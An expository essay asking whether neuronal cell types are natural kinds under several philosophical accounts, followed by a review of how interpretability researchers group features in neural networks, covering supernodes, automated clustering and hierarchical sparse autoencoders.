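A statistical test can show that a cluster is really in the data, but not that it is a cell type. Damaged cells, for example, can form a tight cluster that returns every time an analyst repeats the clustering, yet no neuroscientist would call them a type of neuron. Philosophers have long asked what makes some groupings better than others, and they call the good ones natural kinds. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds*, a kind is natural if it reflects some relevant aspect of the world and not only the interests of the people who use it. "Footwear under $100" reflects a shopper's budget, whereas knowing that a lump of metal is gold lets anyone infer how it will react with mercury or most acids before trying either.

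Neuroscientists want cell types to support the same kind of inference. Philosophers disagree about what a grouping needs to support it, and the same neurons count as a natural kind under some of their accounts but not others.

### Essences and clusters of properties

Essentialists hold that every natural kind has an essence, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* defines as a property or set of properties that is necessary and sufficient for membership. Every atom of gold has 79 protons, nothing else does, and this number helps explain gold's other properties. An atom cannot have 79 and a half protons, so there is nothing between gold and the next element. Essentialists expect all natural kinds to have such sharp boundaries.

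Gross (2023) recounts in *Do Single-cell Experiments Challenge the Concept of Cell Type?* that biologists once thought of cell types in much this way. For much of the twentieth century, they believed that a maturing cell irreversibly commits to making a particular set of proteins, which give the cell its shape and function. Those proteins could then be the essence of the type. Two discoveries undermined this view. Experimenters learned to return specialised cells to an unspecialised state, and single-cell sequencing showed that cells thought to be alike differ a good deal in their gene expression. Battaglia and colleagues found a neuron that raises a similar problem. It contains parvalbumin, somatostatin and neuropeptide Y, so it would have the essence of three kinds at once.

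Wilson, Barker and Brigandt (2007), in *When Traditional Essentialism Fails*, give a more general reason for abandoning essences in biology. Natural selection works on the differences between two tigers, so a biologist cannot ignore them the way a chemist can ignore the differences between two molecules of copper. Variation is therefore part of what a species is, and any typical trait may be missing from some members. The argument from selection does not apply directly to neurons, which do not compete and reproduce within a brain as tigers do, but members of a cortical type may also lack its typical traits. Neuroscientists have found few genes or shapes that every member of a cortical type has and every other neuron lacks.

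The philosopher Richard Boyd proposed a looser account in the late 1980s. On his view, many natural kinds are homeostatic property clusters. Their members tend to share many properties, though no single one is required, and some mechanism keeps the properties together. The word "homeostatic" compares this to the way a body holds its temperature steady. The mechanism distinguishes a kind from a coincidental grouping. If fast firing and a certain axon shape have a common cause, a neuroscientist who sees one has good reason to expect the other.

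The mechanism also determines whether two individuals belong to the same kind when counting their shared properties cannot. Wilson and colleagues imagine a kind with ten typical properties, *a* to *j*. One individual has only *a*, *c*, *e* and *g*, and another has only *b*, *d*, *f* and *h*, so they share none of the ten. They could still belong to one kind if the same causes normally produce all ten properties, which experiments would have to establish.

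Wilson and colleagues count stem cells as a kind, while accepting that the boundary is vague. Stem cells, one of their worked examples, can both renew themselves and produce more specialised cells. Most have no specialised structure and stay in one place, but some skin stem cells have specialised structure, and the stem cells that make blood circulate. Three studies searched for genes that are especially active in stem cells, and only one gene appeared on all three lists. As a stem cell's descendants specialise, they gradually lose the abilities to renew themselves and produce other cells, so no sharp line separates stem cells from their specialised descendants.

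They also distinguish properties that cause a cell's other properties from those that only help identify its type. Some proteins on the surface of a stem cell probably identify it without doing much to make it a stem cell. Parvalbumin might also be mainly a marker in Pvalb neurons.

Boyd's clusters are easily confused with the clusters that a program finds in transcriptomes. Gross compares transcriptomic clustering to pheneticism, a school of biological classification that grouped organisms by overall similarity rather than ancestry. Critics of pheneticism replied that overall similarity is undefined until someone chooses which properties to count and how to weight them. The same difficulty arises with cells. Two cells that differ in only a few genes may do different things, while a cell that is about to divide may differ in many genes from an otherwise identical neighbour. A program that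 weights all genes equally would separate the second pair rather than the first. In practice, biologists do not treat a cluster as a type because of similarity alone. Gross points out that they judge clustering programs by whether the programs recover known types, and usually want evidence of a distinct function before they accept a new one.

### How transcription factors could hold a type together

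If neuronal types are homeostatic property clusters, some mechanism must keep a type's properties together in each neuron for as long as it lives, which in humans can be decades. The leading candidate is a small set of transcription factors.

The worm *C. elegans* has a few neurons that sense gentle touch. Two transcription factors, UNC-86 and MEC-3, bind together to short DNA sequences beside many of the genes these neurons need to function, and switch those genes on. They also switch on the gene for MEC-3 itself, so the cell keeps making MEC-3 after the signals that started the process have gone. The neurobiologist Oliver Hobert calls such factors terminal selectors. Because one pair of proteins controls many genes, the properties those genes produce appear together, and in mutants without a working *mec-3* gene the cells do not develop them.

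A gene that switches itself on can act as a memory, as a small invented model shows. Let *x* be the amount of the transcription factor in a cell. The cell breaks the factor down at a rate equal to *x*, and makes it at the rate

production = 5*x*² / (4 + *x*²).

The amount stops changing when production equals loss, which happens at *x* = 0, 1 and 4. At *x* = 2, production is 2.5 and loss is 2, so the amount rises until it reaches 4. At *x* = 0.5, production is only about 0.3, so the amount falls to 0. The middle value is a tipping point, so a brief signal that pushes *x* above 1 switches the cell on for good, and small disturbances afterwards die away. A real cell has many interacting factors, but the principle is the same. According to Gross, the proposal that cell types are the stable conditions, or attractors, of the whole network of genes goes back to the biologist Stuart Kauffman.

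In 2016, Detlev Arendt and colleagues based a definition of cell types on this mechanism. They proposed that each type has a core regulatory complex, a set of transcription factors that work together to turn on the type's own genes and keep those of other types off. Cells that share a complex can evolve partly independently of other cells. On this definition, two species can have the same cell type even if many of the genes the complex controls have changed since their common ancestor.

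The evidence that transcription factors maintain cell types is stronger for worms than for mice. Experimenters can remove a factor from a worm neuron and see the neuron lose its identity, but nobody has done the equivalent for most of the 5,322 clusters in Yao and colleagues' mouse atlas. The atlas shows that transcription factors differ between clusters, which would be true whether they maintain the types or are only good markers. A terminal selector also explains why a group of properties occurs together, but it doesn't guarantee a gap between that group and its neighbours. Two t-types may share selectors and differ only in how strongly they express some of the target genes, and that expression could vary continuously.

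### Does a kind need a mechanism?

In *Cell Types as Natural Kinds*, Slater (2013) applied an approach inspired by Boyd's to cells in general. He started from the fact that biologists learn a great deal about human muscle cells by studying the same type of cell in mice. He noted that biologists could reasonably classify cells by developmental history, structure, function or location, much as they have several ways to define a species. In *Natural Kindness*, Slater (2014) argued that philosophers should drop the demand for a mechanism.

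One of his arguments, taken from the philosopher Carl Craver, is that the demand is circular. Physically separate mechanisms maintain the liver cells of two different people, so the cells can be of the same kind only if the mechanisms are of the same kind. But that requires a way to decide when two mechanisms are of the same kind. For example, worm neurons that release GABA do not all use the same transcription factor to switch on the genes for it. Grouping these neurons only by their machinery for making GABA would put them together, while grouping them by the factors that control that machinery would split them.

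Slater also argues that a mechanism is not enough to make a grouping reliable. His guests can rely on the thermostat in their room to keep the temperature steady only if the wiring that powers it is sound. He thinks a mechanism is not always necessary, either. Two species of fruit fly that no longer interbreed can stay similar for a long time because nothing has made them diverge.

Slater therefore asks only that the cluster itself be stable, in a sense he calls "cliquish". Imagine five friends who always go out together. If you see three of them at the mall, the other two are probably there as well, although you know nothing about how long they will stay. In a cliquishly stable cluster, likewise, a few of the properties are good evidence for the rest. Roughly,

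Pr(most of the cluster | a few of its properties) is high,

and this holds for many different choices of the few. Suppose that 40% of the inhibitory neurons in some region have most of a certain set of properties. If the figure is 95% among those that use the gene Pvalb and fire fast, and 90% among those that fire fast and contact other cells near the cell body, the properties form a clique.

The probabilities must also stay high under the changes that matter to the science in question. For a neuroscientist, these presumably include a different mouse, a different laboratory and a somewhat older animal, but need not include a different course of evolution. Slater accepts that this makes kinds relative to a field of research.

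The definition does not require individual cells to keep their properties. A stem cell can stop being a stem cell without making "stem cell" a worse category, as long as the properties come and go together.

*Stable Property Clusters and Their Grounds* (2022) defends the requirement that Slater drops, that an account of kinds include whatever binds a kind's properties together. It uses two cases from academic medicine to argue that researchers rely on this. Both views are partly right about neurons. Neuroscientists successfully predicted the behaviour of Pvalb neurons without knowing what maintained their shared properties, so researchers can use a kind without knowing its mechanism. But they need to know more than that two properties have occurred together so far to tell which changes in circumstances will separate them. If they know that both properties depend on one transcription factor,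 for example, they can predict what will happen if a mutation removes it.

### Types in other species and in a dish

Slater suggests that some cell types may be stable in the body but not in a Petri dish. A good test of a type is therefore whether it remains stable across species and surroundings.

In 2025 the BRAIN Initiative Cell Atlas Network released an atlas of the basal ganglia that sorts cells from humans, macaques and marmosets into one shared set of types. Cells from three species would be unlikely to fit the same types if those types were accidents of one laboratory's sample. The agreement is weaker evidence for the finest divisions, because analysts who build such atlases first adjust the data to line up similar cells from different species, which can hide real differences. It would be more convincing to find that a property measured in one species, such as how the cells fire,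 also appears in the matching type of another.

The similarity across species also complicates the dispute over mechanisms. Marmoset and human neurons are alike because both species inherited the same developmental program, and it has changed little in either. No process working today keeps them alike, so the case is closer to Slater's fruit flies than to a thermostat. Within each animal, though, transcription factors may still maintain each neuron's identity.

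In the main experiment of *Identity crisis*, Yang, Tyagi and colleagues tested how a change of surroundings affects neurons. They took cortex from newborn mice, separated the cells and grew them in a dish for 14 days, without the layers or long-distance connections of a brain. They sequenced RNA from the nuclei and kept 14,723 cells. The team used eight programs to compare these cells with neurons from the visual cortex of mice aged 8, 14, 17 or 21 days, and counted each program's match as a vote on the cell's subclass. They also clustered the cultured cells, and accepted a cluster as confidently matched if more than 70% of its cells had the support of at least six of the eight programs.

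The cultured neurons best matched those of the 14-day-old mice, with 80% in confidently matched clusters and all the major subclasses present. That 80% counts every neuron in a matched cluster, including some on which the programs disagreed. The eight votes were also not independent, because all the programs had learned from the same reference cells. Neurons in a newborn mouse have already begun to specialise, so the result shows that a neuron's identity can persist and mature in a dish, but not that it can arise there.

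Inhibitory subclasses kept more of their distinctive gene expression in the dish than excitatory ones did. For each subclass, the team listed the 30 genes that best distinguished it in the dish and the 30 that best distinguished it in the brain, then divided the number of genes on both lists by the total number of different genes across the two. This index was 0.22 to 0.40 for inhibitory subclasses such as Pvalb and Sst, and 0.07 to 0.28 for all but one of the excitatory subclasses. An index of 0.25 means the two lists share 12 of their 30 genes, and 0.40 means they share about 17.

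The team then clustered the cultured neurons again using only 172 genes for ion channels, the pores that control a neuron's electrical behaviour. These clusters matched the subclass labels well among inhibitory neurons (ARI 0.77) but hardly at all among excitatory neurons (0.12). The ARI for all the neurons together was 0.24. Yang and colleagues suggest that inhibitory types need distinct sets of channels because they fire in distinct ways.

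The agreement between the labels and the channel clusters supports the inhibitory types less strongly than agreement between transcriptomes and recorded firing would. The labels and clusters came from the same RNA in the same cells, so a damaged or contaminated cell could distort both. Excitatory neurons may have scored low because their subclasses depend on signals that are missing from a dish, or because the subclasses differ so subtly that the effects of culture hide the differences, as the team notes. The subclasses may also have similar channels in an intact brain, which a score from cultured cells alone cannot rule out.

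### Separating type from state

The cultured neurons had changed in other ways. Genes for building proteins and releasing energy were more active than in the brain, and genes for signalling at synapses were less active. Gene expression also varied more within each subclass. Yang and colleagues attribute much of this to cell state. Some of the extra variation may be technical, since the team detected fewer genes in the cultured cells than in the reference cells.

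The experiment suggests that we can tell type from state by changing a cell's conditions and seeing what stays the same. The Pvalb neurons were still recognisable after two weeks in a dish, so their subclass behaved like a type, while the shift in energy use followed the surroundings, as a state would. A complete test would also return the cells to their old conditions. A change of state should then reverse, while a change that persisted might be a change of type. Yang and colleagues did not do this, and it would be hard with neurons from a dish.

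Two groups of neurons in the culture matched no known subclass. They lay between the main excitatory and inhibitory groups and made less of the usual marker molecules for either. A catalogue based on this culture alone might have listed them as two new types. Yang and colleagues think these may have been ordinary neurons in a state strong enough to mask the genes that identify them, but could not show which subclasses the cells came from.

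In the model of a self-activating gene, a state corresponds to a disturbance that dies away, such as a drop from 4 to 3, and a change of type corresponds to a push past the tipping point. The distinction is useful but not absolute, because how hard a cell must be pushed to change its identity is a matter of degree, and researchers have pushed some specialised cells hard enough to turn them back into unspecialised ones.

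A description of a cell type can include the states its cells enter. Wilson and colleagues allow a kind to have conditional properties. For example, a monarch butterfly has orange wings if it is an adult, but a caterpillar without them is still a monarch. Similarly, the properties of a neuronal type could include using certain genes after the cell has been active. Types may differ in these responses even when they look alike at rest, as some inhibitory t-types do when a mouse starts running.

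### Kinds as paths of development

Serpico and Guala (2025), in *Natural Kinds as Homeorhetic Dynamic Systems*, think philosophers have paid too much attention to what the members of a kind have in common at one moment. They define a kind by the path its members follow over time. A homeorhetic system returns to its path after a small disturbance, whereas a homeostatic one returns to a fixed condition.

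One account uses the biologist Conrad Waddington's picture of a developing cell as a ball rolling down a hillside with branching valleys. On this account, a new kind begins where a valley divides. After that point, the ball can move a little within its valley but cannot easily cross the ridge into the next one.

Cells that look alike may therefore belong to different kinds. In the model above, a cell with 0.9 units of the transcription factor is almost identical to one with 1.1, but the first will fall to 0 and the second will rise to 4. The second belongs with a mature cell at 4, though it hardly resembles one yet. Someone who measured many such cells at one moment would find every value between 0 and 4 and might conclude that there were no kinds. Serpico and Guala call such a continuum a "synchronic artefact", an effect of looking at a single time.

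Serpico and Guala's main example from cell biology is cancer. Tumour cells vary widely and change readily, and many are hard to tell from healthy ones. Serpico and Guala argue that cells between the healthy and cancerous conditions are often unstable and soon settle into one or the other, although they note that some transitions are gradual. They do not discuss neurons, but their account fits some cases in the brain. Maturing oligodendrocytes form a continuous series that is one path rather than a range of types. The excitatory and inhibitory neurons of the cortex, which have separate origins in the embryo, clearly follow different paths.

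The account is less useful for explaining the gradients in the adult cortex. An IT neuron halfway down the range of depths has finished developing and will stay where it is, so measuring it again later would not make the continuum disappear. The types might still have separated at an earlier branch and come to overlap afterwards, but only a record of their development could show this. If the neurons instead took their positions along a gradient of signals in the embryo, as Zeng's account of the cortex suggests, there may never have been a branch. The IT family would then be one kind with continuous variation inside it.

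Serpico and Guala say their account requires developmental paths that are hard, but not impossible, to leave. This is their reply to the objection that reprogrammed cells seem to return to an earlier stage of development. They add that how hard the paths are to leave is a matter for experiment. They also concede that a cell passes many branch points in its life and that researchers choose which ones to care about, so on their account development narrows the choice of kinds but doesn't settle it.

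### Can a continuum contain kinds?

Essentialists require sharp boundaries, so they must deny that cell types that blend into each other are natural kinds. Boyd and Slater require only that properties occur together, which they can do even when some cells lie between two groups. Doctors use categories such as obesity even though body weight varies continuously, and Serpico and Guala accept that such categories can be useful to science.

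"Continuum" covers two situations. In the first, a few cells lie between two dense groups, so the border is vague, but most cells clearly belong to one group or the other. In the second, the cells form an even gradient, and no place for the border is better than any other.

One can measure the difference by moving the border and seeing how much worse the groups predict. If the numbers in the earlier row of twelve evenly spaced cells are firing rates, dividing the row in the middle and predicting each cell's rate from its group's average explains 76% of the variation. Moving the border by one cell, to make groups of five and seven, lowers this only to 73%. If six cells instead fire at 1 and six at 12, the right border explains all the variation, and moving a single cell to the wrong group lowers this to 71%. The groups in the gradient do predict something, but only because they reflect each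 cell's position, which would predict better still.

Valero's view in *Bare Projectibilism and Natural Kinds* fits this result best. He identifies the naturalness of a kind with its projectibility alone, meaning how well one can infer from known members to new ones. Projectibility comes in degrees, so naturalness does too. A section of a gradient would be a natural kind to some extent, and a retinal type with its own light responses, shape and genes would be one to a much greater extent. A weakness of the view is that it treats a t-type cut from an even gradient as a slightly worse version of a real type, when a neuroscientist would do better to stop using the groups and record each cell's position along the gradient.

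### Many purposes, or one set of types?

Philosophers also disagree about whether a set of things has only one correct classification. Monists think it does, and many add that two natural kinds can overlap only if one contains the other, as hydrogen contains its isotopes. Pluralists accept classifications that cut across each other. For example, a biologist can sort the same organisms by ancestry or by what they eat, and each grouping supports good predictions about different things.

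Pluralists can cite plenty of evidence from neurons. Planert and colleagues' e-types were useful for predicting connections although they did not seem to match the t-types, and the destinations of long axons do not readily match the t-types either. A monist could reply that these are incomplete views of a single classification that nobody has worked out yet, and Gouwens and colleagues' met-types are a step toward such a classification. But a pluralist would expect some disagreements between classifications to remain however much anyone measures.

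Pluralism needs a limit, or any grouping would count as natural for someone. Franklin-Hall (2014), in *Natural kinds as categorical bottlenecks*, imagines a person whose only aim in life is to pick out three ceiling fans and a particular geranium. If natural kinds were simply the categories that serve our purposes, these four objects would be a natural kind for that person.

Her solution is to count a category as natural if it serves many different inquirers, including both actual scientists and imaginary ones with somewhat different questions and abilities. She calls such categories bottlenecks because the inquirers' purposes all lead to the same few categories, as liquid in a bottle passes through its neck. This can happen because properties come in clusters, so people interested in different properties may still end up with the same groups. It can also happen because some things do the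 same job in many systems. Her example is the neuron, which responds to chemical signals by releasing chemical signals. This helps explain both what a snail's nerve centres do and what a seal's cerebellum does.

Franklin-Hall is an anti-realist about natural kinds, meaning she thinks that which kinds are natural depends partly on us. Otherwise, she argues, it would be a remarkable coincidence that categories chosen to suit human curiosity matched the natural kinds. A neuroscientist can use her test without settling that question. The Pvalb subclass does well on it because it is useful to people who study firing, axon targets, development or gene expression. A t-type that differs from its neighbour only in a few genes is useful to far fewer people.

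The test can mislead if the inquirers are not independent. Many laboratories study Pvalb neurons because the same genetic tools give easy access to them, and these laboratories may also label their cells with the same atlas. Their agreement then reflects their shared tools more than the brain. Slater describes a stricter test from the nineteenth-century philosopher William Whewell, who thought a classification was natural when different systems of classification converged on the same groups. Retinal ganglion cells come close to meeting this standard, since catalogues based on light response, shape and gene expression largely agree.

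### Five criteria

These accounts supply five criteria for judging a proposed type. No philosopher discussed here demands all of them.

- **Prediction of unmeasured properties.** Membership should tell a researcher something about a cell that played no part in defining the group. Nearly every account requires this, and Valero requires nothing else. The fly neurons whose wiring predicted their role in behaviour meet it well.
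- **Agreement of independent measurements.** Different methods, applied without knowledge of each other's results, should produce the same groups. This is Whewell's test, and Franklin-Hall's is close to it. Retinal types meet it better than cortical t-types do.
- **Stability.** The properties should continue to go together when the animal, the laboratory or the surroundings change. Slater makes this the centre of his account, and Serpico and Guala ask for stability along a path of development. In culture, the inhibitory subclasses were more stable than the excitatory ones.
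- **A sustaining mechanism.** Something should keep the properties together. Boyd requires it and Slater does not. Terminal selectors are good evidence of such a mechanism for some worm neurons, but for most mouse t-types the mechanism is still a hypothesis.
- **Gaps between groups (contested).** Few or no members should lie between one group and the next. Essentialists require this. Serpico and Guala look for gaps between paths of development, which may not show at any one moment, and Boyd and Slater can do without gaps altogether. Major classes of neuron have them, while many neighbouring t-types in the cortex do not.

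## How do researchers group the features of a neural network?

In 2020 Olah and colleagues followed *Zoom In* with a catalogue of the 1,056 units in the first five layers of InceptionV1, which they sorted into families by hand. For each unit, they looked at the images that activate it most, an artificial image adjusted to activate it, and its weights to the layers before and after. Units in one family, called "complex Gabor" units, detect edges at a particular angle, regardless of the edge's exact position or which side is darker. The team pointed out that these units are similar to complex cells, which neuroscientists know from the visual system.

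The researchers called the families ad hoc, and suspected that some were real but many were merely convenient categories. They had studied some units closely enough to fill an article, but had spent only a few minutes on many others. They defended the grouping by noting that biologists classified species long before there was a theory of evolution.

The team had to use judgement when different facts about a unit suggested different families. For example, some units respond to triangles, but later layers often seem to use them only to detect several edges at once. Automatic labels did not settle such cases. One program compared units with categories in annotated images, and its best match for one unit was cats, although that unit appears to detect whiskers that point left.

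Anatomists similarly sorted neurons by eye, though they could not read a cell's connections as Olah and colleagues could read a unit's weights. Olah's team did not report asking others to sort the same units, so there is no measure of agreement like the one DeFelipe and colleagues obtained for interneurons. The best support for the families is that many seem to recur in other vision networks, but the same team judged which families matched.

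### Merging latents by hand

Researchers also build supernodes by hand, but for one prompt at a time. They start from an attribution graph, a diagram of the latents active on the prompt. Its links show how much each latent raises or lowers the activity of other latents and the scores of possible next tokens.

Before researchers merge any latents, a program prunes the graph. It treats all links as positive, regardless of whether they excite or inhibit, and rescales the links into each node so that they add up to 1. It then multiplies the links along each path from a node to the answer, and adds up the results to get the node's influence. Suppose the answer has a link of strength 3 from latent A and one of strength 1 from latent B, and A has a link of strength 3 from latent C and one of strength 1 from latent D. The influences are 0.75 for A, 0.25 for B, 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.56 for C and 0.75 ×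 0.25 = 0.19 for D. A and C together have 75% of the total influence. Adding B would raise this to 89%, so a program that keeps the most influential nodes up to a limit of 80% drops B and D.

Ameisen and colleagues chose a threshold of 80% by hand and call their thresholds arbitrary. On one acronym prompt, a threshold of 95% left 236 nodes, 80% left 55 and 70% left 27, so the threshold partly determines which nodes there are to group.

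There is no fixed rule for merging the remaining latents. Ameisen and colleagues merged latents that are active in similar contexts, promote similar tokens, or have similar links, depending on the claim they wanted to illustrate. They generally wanted the members of a supernode to excite each other and push later nodes in the same direction. They also accepted polysemantic latents that shared a relevant property. Their "Michael Jordan" supernode includes a latent that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to the player's name.

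In the "National Digital Analytics Group" example, the "Digital" supernode excites a supernode of six latents that promote an acronym starting with D. The "Analytics" supernode excites a supernode of just one latent, which promotes A as the next letter. Other supernodes promote "DA" followed by any letter, and "DAG" itself.

The team tested this diagram in the original model by reversing the sign of every activation in one supernode at a time. Reversing the supernode for a word weakened the supernode for its first letter, and reversing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the "DA" supernode. Reversing the single latent for the letter A barely changed the answer until the team multiplied the reversal by five.

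These results support the overall diagram more than the exact membership of the groups. Ameisen and colleagues explain that the effect of one node on the next is almost bound to match the graph, because both depend on the same fixed weights. Only effects that pass through intermediate nodes really test the diagram. For each supernode, the team also reported the range of layers where the intervention changed the answer most. Reversing six latents together cannot show whether all six belong in the group.

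Ameisen and colleagues concede that grouping latents into supernodes is "inherently somewhat subjective" and probably loses information. They did not measure how coherent their supernodes were, and left readers to judge. Supernodes are also hard to compare across prompts. They wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent active on all of them, so a "say during" supernode would have different members on different prompts.

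The closest equivalent to a supernode in neuroscience is the gardener's classification that DeFelipe and colleagues wanted, which groups things by their use. But they meant their categories for many laboratories, whereas a supernode may be used in only one diagram.

### Automating the merger

Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering latents by their directions and by their links in the graph, but neither method produced all the groups they needed. Other researchers have since automated the grouping in several ways.

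*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes a method that runs the model on additional prompts about the same subject and records where each latent is most active. A latent that consistently peaks on "Texas" is named "Texas", and latents with the same name and role form a supernode. Baden and colleagues grouped retinal cells similarly, by their responses to light patterns. To test the supernodes, the researchers suppress the latents for one entity, amplify those for another, and check whether the model's answer switches. For comparison, they intervene on the most influential latents in the graph, whatever their names, up to the same total influence. This control is useful because changing any influential latents may change the answer, even if they have nothing else in common.

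In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) clustered the units of Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, without using an SAE or a transcoder. For each unit, they estimated how much each token in the prompt contributed to its activation and how much the unit contributed to each of the most likely next tokens. They measured how similar two units were on each count and combined the two similarities, *a* and *b*, with a harmonic mean, 2*ab*/(*a* + *b*). If two units respond to the same tokens (similarity 0.9) but promote different next tokens (0.1), their combined similarity is 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.5. The team averaged the combined similarity over the prompts where both units appeared and then clustered the units. This resembles typing fly neurons by their inputs and outputs, but with tokens instead of partner cells.

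The clusters were poorly separated. On a set of questions about state capitals, the average silhouette score was 0.07 with 16 clusters and 0.19 with 64, and the researchers chose the number of clusters by hand. Another version of the method reached 0.27, but its clusters were very unequal in size and more often combined units with opposite effects on the output. Arora and colleagues counted unequal sizes as a fault because they did not want one large cluster to dominate. Neuroscientists would not treat unequal sizes as a fault in general, since real cell types can be very common or very rare. A program that favours equal clusters may split the common types and merge the rare ones.

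When the team silenced the cluster for Dallas and Texas, the probability of "Austin" fell from 96.5% to 52.7%, and that of "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1%. Silencing most of the other clusters had little effect on the model's top answers. These results confirm that the Dallas cluster matters, but they are not fully independent evidence because the clustering had already used each unit's estimated contribution to the answer.

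Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used a language model, GPT-5 mini, to merge latents into groups. The model first describes each latent, based on five texts that activate it and the tokens it promotes or suppresses. It then sorts the 50 most influential latents into named supernodes, assigns the rest in batches, and finally merges or drops groups. They instruct the model to suit the groups to the prompt, so for the Dallas question it might merge the latents for neighbouring states but keep Texas separate. They put the cost at about 5 cents for a small graph and 60 cents for a large one, compared with one to two hours of a researcher's time.

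They compared these automatic supernodes with human-made ones on 15 graphs from Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. In one test, a language model read a summary of a supernode and had to pick which of ten described latents belonged to it. It succeeded 80.8% of the time with the automatic supernodes and 66.6% with the human-made ones, where chance is 10%. In the other test, it had to pick the five texts out of ten that activate members of the supernode. The scores were nearly equal, at 81.7% for the automatic supernodes and 81.8% for the human-made ones, where chance is 50%.

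The test on texts, where the scores were equal, is the fairer comparison. GPT-5 mini formed its groups by reading descriptions, so a test that uses descriptions favours those groups. Neither test measures whether people and the language model put the same latents together. An adjusted Rand index (ARI) would measure this.

The intervention results are better evidence. In 97 of 100 questions that require an intermediate step, such as Texas in the Dallas question, the method found a supernode for that step. Suppressing these supernodes made the correct answer less likely, and doubling their activity made it more likely. The method did worse on arithmetic, where Patel and colleagues found its labels too coarse to capture the known structure of the computation. The method does not use the latents' layers, positions or links, all of which a human annotator can use.

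### Similar directions and shared activity

Supernodes belong to one prompt, but researchers can also group the latents of a whole dictionary, for example by comparing their directions. Because each direction has length 1, the cosine similarity of two latents is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. In the earlier example with French text at (1, 0), legal text at (0.6, 0.8) and recipes at (−0.6, 0.8), the similarity is 0.6 for French and legal text, 0.28 for legal text and recipes, and −0.6 for French and recipes. A clustering program would therefore join French and legal text first.

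Grouping features by the similarity of their directions is the closest parallel to clustering cells by their transcriptomes, since both methods compare long lists of numbers. But features with similar directions are not necessarily related. When Elhage and colleagues' toy network stored five features as a pentagon, neighbouring features had a cosine similarity of about 0.31 only because five directions had to fit into two dimensions.

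Researchers can also group latents by how often they are active together. Suppose that an "animal" latent is active on 100 inputs and a "dog" latent on 20, and that they share 19 of those inputs. The Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared inputs by the number on which either latent is active, is 19/101, or about 0.19. A high value suggests that two latents are near-duplicates. Conditional probabilities also show whether the overlap is lopsided. Here, "animal" is active on 95% of the inputs that activate "dog", but "dog" is active on only 19% of those that activate "animal". This asymmetry suggests that "animal" is the broader latent, so researchers can use it to build a hierarchy.

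Neuroscientists also group neurons by shared activity, and Deng and Jin applied tools from that work to latents. The main risk is that two latents may be active together because their subjects often occur together, even if neither is a kind of the other. A latent that is active on nearly every input would look like the parent of all the rest. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, describes a similar objection from Cao and colleagues, who built a tree into an SAE. They argued that even if a parent is active whenever its child is, this does not prove that their meanings form a hierarchy, so they added a condition on how the latents reconstruct the activation.

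### Building a hierarchy into training

An ordinary SAE can damage a hierarchy as it learns, a problem called feature absorption. Suppose that a network represents "animal" as (1, 0) and whatever is special to dogs as (0, 1), so that a dog gives the activation (1, 1). If the SAE has one latent for each of these directions, their activities on a dog add up to 2. A single dog latent at (0.71, 0.71) needs an activity of only 1.41, so the sparsity penalty favours it. The "animal" latent then does not activate on dogs and comes to mean "animals except dogs".

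Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, try to prevent it. In one version, the first 96 latents might have to reconstruct the activation on their own, then the first 288, and so on up to the full dictionary. Training minimises the sum of the errors:

error with 96 latents + error with 288 latents + … + error with 6,144 latents.

96 latents are too few to give each breed of dog its own, so the early latents have to cover broad features. Another version instead nests the number of active latents, so it must reconstruct each activation from its 64 most active latents, then from the top 128, and so on. Other designs fix the tree in advance. The H-SAE, for example, gives each broad latent its own small set of narrower ones.

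In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) compared an ordinary SAE with five designs that might produce hierarchies. They trained each SAE on the activations of three image-processing networks, including CLIP, which learned from images and their captions. For CLIP, they used 500,000 images to build the hierarchies and another 500,000 to evaluate them. The H-SAE has a fixed tree. For the other SAEs, they made one latent the parent of another if it was active in at least 90% of the cases where the child was, giving more weight to cases of strong activity. They then removed small fragments and latents with too many children.

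They wanted a child latent to be more specific than its parent, and measured specificity by how similar the images that activate a latent are to one another. They also checked whether siblings were activated by similar images, whether an active parent usually had an active child, and whether parent and child became more active together. The results for CLIP include the following, averaged over three seeds.

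| SAE design | Latents in the hierarchy | At the third level or deeper | Average Jaccard index of siblings | Variance not reconstructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2,120 | 80 | 0.02 | 11.0% |
| Separate groups with different penalties | 974 | 3 | 0.01 | 13.6% |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionaries | 1,012 | 2 | 0.02 | 10.7% |
| Matryoshka, nested activity | 3,341 | 1,147 | 0.32 | 11.2% |
| Fixed tree (H-SAE) | 6,137 | 0 | 0.00 | 11.5% |
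| One latent at a time (matching pursuit) | 0 | 0 | – | 6.1% |

Even in the ordinary SAE, about a third of the latents formed a hierarchy, and most children were more specific than their parents. Only the Matryoshka SAE with nested activity had a substantial third level. Part of that depth may come from near-duplicates, since about 1,700 of that SAE's latents had a Jaccard index above 0.5 with their closest sibling.

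The H-SAE's tree was the tidiest but the least meaningful. Child features were almost never more specific than their parents, and many had no recognisable subject. The H-SAE still reconstructed the activations nearly as well as the ordinary SAE, so reconstruction error would not have revealed the problem. Nellen and colleagues produced similarly misleading, cleanly separated groups by pushing neurons into clusters.

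Absorption also persisted in a milder form. In every design that produced a hierarchy, many parent features became less active as their child features became more active, though both stayed on. Grandien and colleagues call this soft absorption and suggest that SAEs may need weaker sparsity constraints.

To check their measures, the team applied them to ImageNet, a collection of images that people have sorted into a hierarchy of categories. Child categories scored as more specific than their parents in 94% of cases. This shows that the specificity measure can identify a good hierarchy, but it does not validate the hierarchies that the SAEs produced. For those, the team measured specificity using activations from the same networks that the SAEs were trained on. The SAE hierarchies were also similar in size across seeds, but this does not show that they contained the same groups.

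One of the learned groups contained swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables. Grandien and colleagues attribute this to the word "pool" in CLIP's captions. The group matches human categories poorly, but it may accurately describe how CLIP represents these objects. Agreement with human categories therefore cannot be the only test of a grouping.

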